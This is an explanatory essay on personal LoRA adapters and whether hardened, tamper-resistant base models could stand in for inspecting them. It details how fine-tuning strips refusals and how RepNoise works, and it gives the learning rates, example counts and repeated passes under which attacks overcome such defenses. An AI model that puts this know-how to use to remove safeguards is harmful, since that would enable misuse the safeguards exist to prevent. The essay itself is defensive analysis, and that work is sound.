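# Can tamper-resistant base models replace the inspection of personal adapters?

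## Personal adapters and the two ways to keep them safe

A large language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer sets these weights by training the model on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Normally everyone who uses the finished model gets the same weights. A personal adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on one person's messages, ratings or notes and added to the shared model, or base model, for that person alone.

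The developer can examine the base model for as long as it likes before release, but it may never see any of the adapters. One proposal is to accept this and train the base model so that later training cannot easily make it harmful. Whether that can replace inspecting the adapters depends a good deal on how adapters work and who trains them.

### Fine-tuning and refusal

Fine-tuning means training a working model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In each training step, the program runs a few examples through the model, measures how far the answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and people choose very different values. The sample command in Apple's guide for app developers, *Foundation Models adapter training*, uses 0.001. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*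 (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) uses 0.00001. A random seed is the number from which a program derives its chance decisions, such as the order of the examples. With a different seed, the same settings and data produce somewhat different weights.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through the same process. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that human graders prefer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* as the industry's predominant way of reducing misuse. Further training can undo the refusals, and they cite several earlier studies in which slight changes to the weights, sometimes just a few steps of fine-tuning, removed such safeguards.

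### How an adapter changes the model

Full fine-tuning alters every weight and leaves behind a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the usual way to build an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

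W' = W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The constant s scales BA. Training starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model is initially an exact copy of the base model. Each training step changes B and A and leaves W unchanged.

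A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so the adapter needs 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. (The general count is r(d + k); *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with the same width and rank.) Adapting sixty-four such matrices at rank 8 takes 4.19 million numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives the same size for one user's adapter on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against 35 terabytes as full copies.

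An adapter can still have a large effect. The product BA fills all 16.8 million positions, so it can change every entry of W, although only in patterns that eight directions can express. The formula doesn't limit the size of these changes. Hu and colleagues also point out that BA can be permanently added to W and the result stored as ordinary weights, so the model runs no slower than before. After that, no separate adapter file is needed, and a reviewer would have to subtract the original W to recover the change.

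### One adapter per user

Giving each person a private piece of a shared model predates today's chatbots. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2021 system, UserAdapter, that learned one short vector per user while the underlying model stayed frozen. The reference point for LoRA is *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), in which Tan, Zeng and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on a task using many other people's records and merged the result into the base. They then trained a separate adapter for each of the 100 users with the longest histories, using only that user's records. On film tagging, where the model guesses which tag a particular user would choose, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.0%. The gains on most other tasks were smaller.

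Tan and colleagues wanted users to own their models, and their argument is more persuasive if users can train them at home. Geyko and colleagues showed that this is possible by training rank-8 adapters for a model of three billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro. They went through each user's history three times, one record per step. A history of 405 records took 1,215 steps, a little under two hours and about half a battery charge. Film-tagging histories had a median of 36 records and took a median of three minutes. The phone's adapters improved accuracy by 12.0 points over all queries, compared with 12.7 for adapters trained on a server. When the researchers trained each server adapter on another user's history, the gain fell to 1.2 points, so most of the benefit came from training on the user's own history. The benefit also varied by task, and personal adapters added less than one point on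 news categorization and headline writing.

These runs give a rough idea of how much further training the base model has to withstand from an ordinary user. They range from about a hundred steps to about three thousand (the longest history in the study would need 2,961), at a low learning rate. The training data were film tags and product reviews, and a person's real correspondence would be messier.

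Later designs may change what there is to review. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) centrally train a second network that generates a LoRA for each user on the user's device, without any training there. Sui and colleagues doubt that people need private adapters. They found that 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Their system keeps nearly everything in shared components and fits only eight numbers per person. If designs like this became standard, a developer could test most of what runs on a user's phone before shipping it.

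For now, personal adapters seem to be mainly a research practice. Geyko and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the models on phones ship with identical weights to every user. Apple let outside developers train adapters for its on-device model, but each adapter was for a specialized task in an app, not for an individual person. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* stated that Apple no longer supports these adapters as of OS 27. Microsoft similarly lets developers train adapters for Phi Silica, a language model that runs on Windows machines. The big assistants personalize by other means. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and Claude Code records their preferences in notes.

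The closest thing to a released trainer of personal models is Mindverse's *Second Me*, an open-source prototype that people train and host on their own computers. *AI-native Memory 2.0* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes its automated pipeline, which turns a person's documents into training examples, fine-tunes a seven-billion-weight model on them with a LoRA-type method, and grades the result. The four reported grades measure how well the model recalls and uses the person's records, and none measures refusal.

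### Why nobody reviews them

In its guide, Apple told app developers to evaluate each adapter for AI safety. That is reasonable for a company with one adapter and an engineer to test it. But a person whose phone trained an adapter overnight has no tests to run and no reason to suspect that any are needed. The base model's developer can't test the adapter either, because it has no copy.

The developer also could not simply ask users to upload their adapters for review. Training happens on the device to keep the user's history private, and uploading the adapter would expose some of that history. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *Heirloom* that a personal adapter retains information learned from the user's choices, and that attackers can probe a LoRA-tuned model to find out whether a given record was in its training data.

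The number of adapters also makes inspection harder. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a future with millions of persistent personal models on one shared base, each updated repeatedly, so even a thorough review would soon be out of date. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026, and an adapter fits only the version it was trained for. They propose having the phone build a replacement by imitating the old personal model, but this produces another set of weights that nobody has inspected. The process took 38 minutes for one upgrade.

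Some adapters can still be reviewed despite privacy concerns and the number of adapters. Under Mind Lab's plan, companies would routinely name, evaluate and roll back adapters, which is feasible when the adapters are stored on a company's servers. Review is harder when an adapter never leaves the user's phone.

### Hardening, inspection and two kinds of user

The two main ways to keep personal adapters safe are hardening and inspection. Hardening means training the base model before release so that later training cannot easily remove its safeguards; researchers call such a model tamper-resistant. The developer does this once for all future adapters and needs no access to private data. Inspection means examining each finished adapter, through its weights or the behaviour of the model that carries it, to try to catch faults that no test of the base model could reveal. Li, Liu and colleagues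 (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Hardening comes before fine-tuning and inspection after it. Defences that act during fine-tuning restrict the training itself, and a phone maker that supplies the training software could combine some of them with either hardening or inspection.

How much protection is enough depends on the user. Qi and colleagues distinguish an average case, in which a person fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons and accidentally weakens its safeguards, from a worst case, in which a person sets out to remove them. Even training on harmless data can cause the accidental kind. Both hardening methods they examined address the worst case, which also draws most of the policy interest because one successful attacker is enough where a model could help to cause a catastrophe.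 A defense could also make a limited promise that falls between the two cases. Qi and colleagues mention the ratings for household safes, where a TL-15 label certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes.

Most personal adapters are the average case, in which the owner wants something like better film tags. The phone's software picks the learning rate and the number of steps, and the data is whatever the owner happened to write. An attacker chooses all three and can keep trying until some combination works. So a hardened model might fail against every serious attacker and still work well for ordinary users.

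A model that resists attackers may still be unsafe when ordinary users train it on their own data. It would be safe for them too if it resisted every possible change to its weights, but no test establishes this. Each test covers a list of attacks, which is unlikely to include training on a month of somebody's email.

The same problem arises with both kinds of user. Hardening shapes W, but the model that answers the user runs on W + sBA, and the developer has tested that sum only at its starting point, where B is zero. Calling a base model tamper-resistant therefore predicts that training from W will not easily lead to a harmful sum, although nobody has tested the sums that training might produce. Because the prediction is about training, it applies less clearly to an adapter that another network generates in one pass, as in the design of Augenstein and colleagues. In that case, though, the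 developer has the other network and can test the adapters it produces.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how much an adapter's behavior depends on its base model. They took personal adapters trained on one version of Qwen3-4B, an open model, and loaded them onto a refreshed version with the same architecture, so W changed but B and A did not. Film-tagging accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model changed 23% of the answers that had previously been right. This result concerns film tagging rather than refusals, and the effect on safety may well be larger or smaller. Still, it is evidence against judging either part alone, as a developer would by testing W without the adapter, or an inspector would by reading B and A without the base model.

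## The case for hardening the shared model

Hardening began as a response to the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and pass on. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk about one of the two main hardening methods, Mazeika (2024) says that open models spread the benefits of AI and speed up safety research, but that publishing them also makes them available to terrorist groups. The safeguards on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, withstood hostile prompts fairly well, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed them, by Mazeika's account within about a week of release. If refusals could survive further training, a developer could publish the weights at less risk.

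The same reasoning appeals to anyone who would like to leave personal adapters unreviewed. It has five premises.

### The argument

The developer acts once, before release, and cannot intervene afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because the copies on other people's machines will keep working. Developers similarly cannot reach an adapter that never leaves its owner's phone.

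Filters outside the model don't solve this, because users can switch them off. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, point out that users can remove an open model's output filter by deleting a few lines of code. Reddit users posted a tutorial for removing the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion "in 5 seconds". A model can't run without its weights, so a safeguard that must survive has to be built into them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call a model fundamentally unsafe if its safeguards are easy to remove, however well it behaves before anyone retrains it.

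One hardened model also protects every adapter that people build on it. Defenses that act during or after fine-tuning add work to each user's training run, as *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains. With hardening, the developer does the work once, and every later run starts from the same protected weights. Providers usually don't repeat safety training after each user's run, according to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), because it takes too much computation and could undo some of the customization the user wanted. If a million adapters share one base model, hardening it takes almost no work per adapter, while the work of inspection grows with every new user.

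The fourth premise is that the developer needs neither the user's data nor the finished adapter, which protects the user's privacy. The defense in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), for instance, takes place entirely within the provider's own safety training, before any user data exists, and adds no computation when the model answers. Privacy probably matters more for personal adapters than for anything else people fine-tune.

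Finally, hardening can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper behind Mazeika's talk, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect their method only to raise an attacker's initial costs. They also give a legal reason for hardening. Tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and if strangers can easily modify a model to cause critical harm, its developer may have failed to do so.

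If all this is right and the protection is good enough, a reviewer checking the adapters for lost refusals would find very few. The argument depends heavily on what "good enough" means.

### Four conditions for success

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives the usual definition of an immunized model. In it, M is the original model, M* is the hardened one, and M*[t] is the hardened model after t steps of further training. The attacker has a dataset D_harmful of harmful requests with compliant answers, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The score f measures how harmful the model's output is, g measures how capable the model is, and φ is the highest harmfulness the developer will accept. A model counts as immunized if it meets four conditions.

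Resistance comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that harmful training never works, however long it lasts:

f(M*[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ for every t

Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, t_max, which the developer tries to make as large as possible. Rosati and his co-authors suggest setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They also consider a laxer standard, under which the hardened model only has to be less harmful than an unhardened one after the same attack, but they regard it as a research goal, not a defense. For a personal adapter, weak resistance would mean that the phone still refuses dangerous requests even after its owner has trained it for t_max steps on nothing but dangerous answers.

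Stability means that hardening leaves the model about as capable as before on an ordinary reference dataset, D_ref:

g(M*[0], D_ref) ≈ g(M[0], D_ref)

Someone who hasn't trained an adapter should notice no difference. The model also shouldn't become easier to trick with a cleverly worded prompt.

Generalization concerns harmful data that the developer never had. Let D_harm and D'_harm be disjoint subsets of D_harmful. If the developer used only D_harm to produce M*, M* should still resist training on D'_harm. This is in-domain generalization when both subsets contain the same kind of harmful data, such as toxic text. It is cross-domain when, for example, the developer hardened the model against toxic text and the attacker trains it to answer criminal questions. How much cross-domain generalization to expect is an open question. Personal adapters make the generalization condition unavoidable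 because the developer has promised not to look at what people train on.

Trainability means that the hardened model learns a harmless task, D_ok, about as well and as quickly as the original:

g(M*[t₁], D_ok) ≈ g(M[t₂], D_ok), where |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small allowance for extra steps. Training on a phone should improve film tagging as much as it would without hardening, and use roughly the same share of the battery. The recommended test uses tasks that the model does badly before training. Film tagging would qualify, but news categorization, another task in the phone study by Geyko and colleagues, would not, because personal adapters barely helped there and a hardened model's failure to learn could go undetected.

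These conditions leave out the case that matters most for adapters. Resistance limits harmfulness after harmful training, and trainability protects capability after harmless training. Neither limits harmfulness after harmless training, which is what nearly every owner of an adapter will do. The missing condition is easy to write. If M*[t, D_user] is the hardened model after t steps on one person's own data, and D_test is a set of harmful requests, then

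f(M*[t, D_user], D_test) ≤ φ

should hold for every user and every t that the phone's software allows. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, who built a hardening method around the four conditions, did have this danger in mind. They wanted to prevent the harmful result whether harmful or benign training caused it, and ran some tests of the benign case. But a model can satisfy all four conditions as written and still fail this one.

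### The attacker's budget

Weak resistance depends on a correct assumption about how long the attacker will keep going. Tamirisa and colleagues assume a compute-bounded adversary, who can change the weights in any way but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They rule out anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the model's original training budget, because that person could build a model without safeguards. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also assumes a limited budget and lets the attacker choose the training settings.

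Henderson and colleagues turn the comparison with starting from scratch into a measure. Suppose an attacker has n harmful examples, D_n, and tries many training procedures a. Let P be the resulting performance on the harmful task, θ the released weights and θ_random a set of random ones. The released model's advantage is

E(n) = max P(a(θ, D_n)) − max P(a(θ_random, D_n))

where each maximum is over the procedures the attacker can afford to try. Ideally E(n) is zero or below, so that the attacker gains nothing by using the released model. They define a similar measure for computing costs, where the question is how much computation the released weights save on the way to a given level of performance.

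The cost of training from scratch limits the value of hardening, and that cost is falling. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that cost roughly $10 million to train. If better hardware and algorithms keep cutting costs by a combined factor of 4.2 a year, the same training will cost less than $100,000 in about four years. At that rate, for a safeguard to cost $10,000 to break in three years, it must cost about $700,000 to break today. The most durable safeguard in the essay, filtering dangerous text out of the original training data, resisted 10,000 training steps on a model of about seven billion weights, or roughly $200 of computing. These are rough estimates and the trend in algorithms may not continue, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between $200 and $700,000.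 The essay's conclusion is that safeguards in open weights are best seen as a way to gain time.

That makes household safes an apt comparison. Qi and colleagues want developers of hardened models to make claims as specific as a safe's TL-15 label, unless they are prepared to test every way of modifying the weights. A comparable label might cover supervised fine-tuning for 500 steps within a stated range of learning rates. But a burglar risks being interrupted, whereas someone retraining a downloaded model does not, so needing more steps only adds to the time and computing required.

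Ordinary users are more like the burglar, because the phone's software stops the training for them. But counting steps is a misleading way to compare them with attackers, because the number of examples in a step varies. According to Qi and colleagues, four of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues originally used ran for 1,000 steps with 32 or 64 examples in each, which comes to between 32,000 and 64,000 examples. The longest history in the phone study needs 2,961 steps, but each step uses a single record and the run goes through the same 987 records three times. The phone's owner therefore takes more steps than the attacker but uses far fewer examples.

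Supporters of hardening could reasonably argue that a model that withstands an expert with tens of thousands of harmful examples should also withstand someone with a thousand product reviews. The attacker's data is very likely more damaging in most cases. But training on product reviews moves the weights in different directions than training on harmful answers, which is what the developer hardened the model against.

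### From open weights to private adapters

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed their method for openly released weights. Rosati and colleagues designed theirs for open weights too, as well as for stolen weights and commercial services that let customers fine-tune a model. *Targeted Vaccine* and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* are about such services, where the provider runs the training itself. None of them proposed hardening as a replacement for reviewing private adapters, and using it that way goes well beyond their claims. Those claims are modest even for the original setting. Rosati and colleagues expect their method to supplement other defenses, Tamirisa and colleagues say much the same of tamper resistance in general, and Henderson and colleagues present their method as a complement to access controls.

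The claim that safeguards must be in the weights is weaker for phones than for open models. A person who trains Second Me at home has full control of the weights and the code around them, much like anyone else with an open model. A phone maker keeps more control. It supplies the training software, and it can replace the base model, as Apple did several times in about a year. It can also build into the operating system a filter that few owners could remove and fewer would want to. The developer therefore has more than one chance to act. The arguments from cost and privacy are just as strong on phones, and they are the better reasons for hardening a model that will carry personal adapters.

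### What a substitute would have to do

Hardening the shared model is worthwhile as a supplement to inspection if it helps at all. Replacing inspection is a much higher standard, because hardening would have to make it safe to leave personal adapters uninspected.

The protection would have to last for as long as people keep training. An adapter trained for 100 more steps every night would pass 36,000 steps in a year, far beyond the 500 in the usual threat model. Software that restarted from a blank adapter each time would avoid this accumulation. The protection would also have to work for nearly everyone. If it failed in one adapter out of a thousand, a million users would have a thousand unsafe models that nobody would examine.

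Hardening would also have to cover the harms that matter. Henderson and colleagues assume that the developer has identified each harmful use in advance and has data for it, whereas an inspector may happen to find a problem that nobody had listed. Hardening also preserves only the safety that a model already has, so a request that the base model answers badly will probably get a bad answer with the adapter too. There is some evidence that the coverage is narrow. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) compares several hardened versions of Llama-3-8B with its own defense, which acts during fine-tuning, using harmful user data that differs from the provider's. The hardened models did substantially worse, and the paper's explanation is that they fit the provider's harmful examples too closely. The comparison isn't neutral, since the paper promotes a rival method, but the concern is relevant to personal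 adapters because few personal histories will resemble a provider's dataset.

Personalization would also have to keep working. Rosati and his co-authors made trainability an optional condition, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training, but a personal adapter can't work without it. In the same comparison, the hardened models were also worse at learning the users' tasks. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that, with their own method, harmless users must keep material like the restricted knowledge out of their training data, or the resulting model may perform poorly. A company can screen its dataset for such material, but a microbiology student whose phone trains on her lecture notes can't be expected to. If her adapter stops working, she will have an innocent reason to look for a model without the hardening.

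## Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues designed representation noising, or RepNoise, to meet all four conditions for an immunized model, including the optional one, that the model can still learn harmless tasks. The method damages the model's internal representations of harmful text, leaving little that later training on such text could use.

### What safety training leaves behind

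A language model processes text in a stack of layers (Llama-2-7B has 32). For every token, which is a word or part of a word, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. The activations for a text are the model's representation of it. Before its safety training, a model has usually been trained on plenty of material about crime, and it represents this material well enough to write more of it.

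Safety training seems to change little of this. The survey by Li and colleagues describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stayed intact. In another experiment, researchers removed a single direction from a model's activations, and the model stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added the direction, it refused harmless ones too. If refusal is such a small addition, an attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything about crime. A few training steps remove the refusal, and the model can then answer using the representations it already has.

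More refusal training wouldn't fix this, and it didn't help in Rosati and colleagues' tests. RepNoise therefore changes the model's representations directly.

### The three terms of the loss

The method needs paired data. Each pair has one harmful question, such as a request for tips on picking pockets, with a safe answer and a harmful one. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

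The stability term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary prediction error on the safe answers. Reducing it keeps the model refusing harmful requests and stops the other two terms from damaging its language ability.

The ascent term, ℓ_ascent, is the prediction error on the harmful answers. An attacker tries to reduce this error, and the minus sign makes RepNoise increase it. The error has no upper limit and could outweigh the other terms, so the program uses its logarithm.

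The noise term, ℓ_noise, measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If the activations looked like the same noise whatever the answer said, they would carry no information about the answer for later layers to recover.

The program masks the question out of the noise and ascent terms because both answers share it. A model has to understand a question about picking pockets to refuse it. When Rosati and colleagues removed this masking, their strongest attack succeeded.

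The constants α and β set the weights of the last two terms. In the main experiment, α was 1 and β was 0.001. The paper's pseudocode swaps the two symbols, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the method.

Both terms were necessary. Without the noise term, harmfulness after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the ascent term, it rose to 0.74. Even a weak attack then produced 0.77, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model, so adding noise alone apparently made harmful training easier.

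### Measuring the distance to noise

The derivation of RepNoise starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard way to compare two probability distributions. Calculating it requires knowing the distribution of harmful activations, but a developer has only samples from that distribution. The divergence also isn't a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes its value.

RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, which needs only samples. Let z and z′ be activations from harmful answers, and n and n′ random draws from the Gaussian. A function k scores the similarity of two points, close to 1 when they are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. Then

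MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2E[k(z, n)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If the harmful activations have the same distribution as the noise, a harmful point is on average as similar to a noise point as to another harmful point, and the three terms cancel to zero. If the harmful activations form clusters of their own, the first term is large, the last is small, and the total is positive. The formula is also smooth, so ordinary training can reduce it step by step.

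The program calculates this distance separately at every layer and averages the results. Noise in the last layer alone would leave the earlier representations intact, and an attacker could train the end of the model to use them again. Within each layer, RepNoise takes the activations just before the layer adds them to the running total from the layers below, because the activations of neighboring layers look much alike after the addition. The program also computes the ascent term layer by layer. It applies the model's output stage to each layer's activations, as if the model ended there, and increases the error of the resulting predictions.

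Hardening is several times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. An attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes, while hardening Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 pairs took nearly two hours on four graphics processors. The hardening run still cost only about 2.80 Canadian dollars at the rental price given in the paper.

### Resistance in the 2024 tests

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and compliant answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. Each attack used one pass through 1,000 or 10,000 examples at one of three learning rates. Afterward the model answered harmful questions that were not in the training data, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The table gives the average probabilities.

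| Model | Before attack | 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.00006, 1,000 | 0.00006, 10,000 | 0.00008, 1,000 | 0.00008, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
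| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The undefended model ended between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. Security Vectors is an interesting comparison for phones because it requires control of the user's training. The provider first trains an adapter on harmful data, then keeps it switched on and frozen while the user trains. This adapter lets the model predict harmful text well already, so it should have little left to learn from the user's training. Rosati and colleagues tested a simplified version, which worked at the lowest learning rate and failed at the highest.

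These figures are the best case for the defender because the researchers hardened the model on the same harmful examples they used to attack it. A developer won't have an attacker's data. When the researchers instead hardened the model on 5,000 examples and attacked it with 5,000 others from BeaverTails, harmfulness still stayed between 0.08 and 0.12, but the protection mostly failed against harmful data from other sources.

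The method also worked on the task of continuing toxic text. Toxicity after the attacks was at most 0.07, compared with 0.40 to 0.74 without a defense. On Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, harmfulness never exceeded 0.12.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model refused. Some of the Qwen models stopped writing coherent sentences during the attack. When asked whether one may steal corn from the roadside, one of them wrote about corn being "considered stolen by people who are eating corn." The hardened Llama-2-7B-chat also lost its fluency at learning rates of 0.00004 and 0.00007, which lie between the rates in the table, while the undefended model wrote fluent harmful answers. A broken model is a good outcome for someone worried about misuse, but it would be a bad one for an owner whose messages happened to resemble the harmful data.

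A high score is also weak evidence that an answer would help anyone commit a crime, because the classifier measures whether the answer looks harmful. A model that had random weights before the attack scored 0.82 to 0.86 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, because it had learned to imitate their wording. As a check, the researchers had a GPT-4 model grade answers from three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on a scale from 1 to 5. The original scored 1.23, the attacked model 4.27, and the attacked RepNoise model 1.81, so the two measures broadly agree.

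### Does depth explain the resistance?

Rosati and colleagues attribute the result to depth, meaning that RepNoise removes harmful information from every layer. They tested this mainly by freezing part of the model during hardening and then attacking the model as before. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

| Frozen during hardening | 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.00006, 1,000 |
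|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defense had no effect when the first layers were frozen, and it survived only the weakest attack when the middle layers were frozen. Hardening evidently has to reach the early layers. The measured weight changes fit this, since RepNoise changed the weights fairly evenly throughout the model, while a defense with only the stability and ascent terms made its largest changes near the end.

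One row looks wrong, because freezing the last layer alone let the larger attack succeed, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include the last layer, did not. The most likely explanation is chance, since the outcome varies a good deal from run to run. The difference between early and late layers is large enough to hold up despite some of this variation, but the middle rows are less reliable.

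The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless examples using only the model's activations. If hardening had removed the relevant information, the probe should have done worse. It did clearly worse on an early version of RepNoise with β set to 4. On the version used for the main results, with β at 0.001, its accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could easily be chance. The strongest attack broke a model with β at 4, leaving it at 0.65, so the setting that removed more information by this measure was less resistant to attack.

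The theory has a similar problem. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. Write X for the harmful text, Z for the model's representation of it, and Y for the output. Because the output depends on the text only through the representation,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

so a representation that reveals nothing about the text leaves the output nothing to work with. This much is standard. The original paper goes further and argues that reducing I(X; Z) also makes it less likely that training will reach harmful weights.

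Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed that removing harmful information from a model's representations doesn't guarantee that the model will resist tampering. In their counterexample, the input X is −1 or +1, the harmful answer Y equals X, and the model computes Z = aX. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so Z is always zero and reveals nothing about Y. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, after which Z always equals Y.

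A paper with the same first author as RepNoise reports a test on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. The researchers trained away an ability, then multiplied one group of weights by 32 and divided another by 32. The two changes cancel, so every output stayed the same, but recovering the ability took 25 steps instead of 280. An attacker could use this trick on a downloaded model, though there would be no reason for the training software on a phone to use it. The researchers still consider removing information potentially useful; they deny only that it guarantees slow recovery.

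Researchers also disagree about what slows harmful training. The original derivation treats large gradients (the slopes that determine each training step) as an obstacle to reaching harmful weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* concludes nearly the opposite for an idealized loss, where small gradients slow the attacker and large ones let the loss fall quickly. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) likewise describe RepNoise as an attempt to remove the usable signal from the attacker's gradient. They add that such a method protects only the representations present at release, since nothing keeps them noisy once someone starts training. Where RepNoise works, it may well do so for a different reason than its derivation gives.

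### What the hardened model could still do

Hardening barely affected general ability. Llama-2-7B-chat lost at most two percentage points on any of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its score fell from 46% to 45% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and from 74% to 72% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The hardened model was more reluctant to answer. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of the safe prompts and the hardened model 71%, with partial answers making up most of the difference. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small. A 17-point drop in full answers seems large for a phone assistant, and every owner would notice it, including those who never train an adapter.

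For trainability, the researchers chose five tasks that turn a written description into a structured record, such as a video game's title, release year and platforms. Both models were poor at this to begin with. After one pass through the training data, their scores for overlap with the correct wording were almost identical:

| Task | No defense, before → after | RepNoise, before → after |
|---|---|---|
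| Video games | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 |
| Restaurants | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| Mixed facts | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| News | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 |
| Weather | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 |

This is good evidence that hardening doesn't block harmless learning in general. It is weaker evidence about personal adapters, because the training sets had about 5,000 to 63,000 examples. A hardened model that learned a little more slowly might catch up over thousands of examples but not over the 36 records of a typical film-tagging history. Rosati and colleagues also saw signs that harmless training might weaken the protection.

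### Limits reported in the original paper

RepNoise provides weak resistance, and the paper roughly shows its limits. With 10,000 examples, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0003 brought harmfulness to 0.74, about the level of an undefended model. Two passes through the same examples also succeeded at learning rates of 0.00008 and above. So an attacker who fails in one pass could run a second, which would take perhaps half an hour.

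Training a personal adapter can stay within these limits or exceed them. The runs in the phone study used far fewer examples than this attack, at a learning rate lower than any in the main tests. But the rate in Apple's sample command is more than three times the one that broke RepNoise. Adapters generally need higher rates than full fine-tuning, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but it isn't safe to assume that training on a phone uses mild settings.

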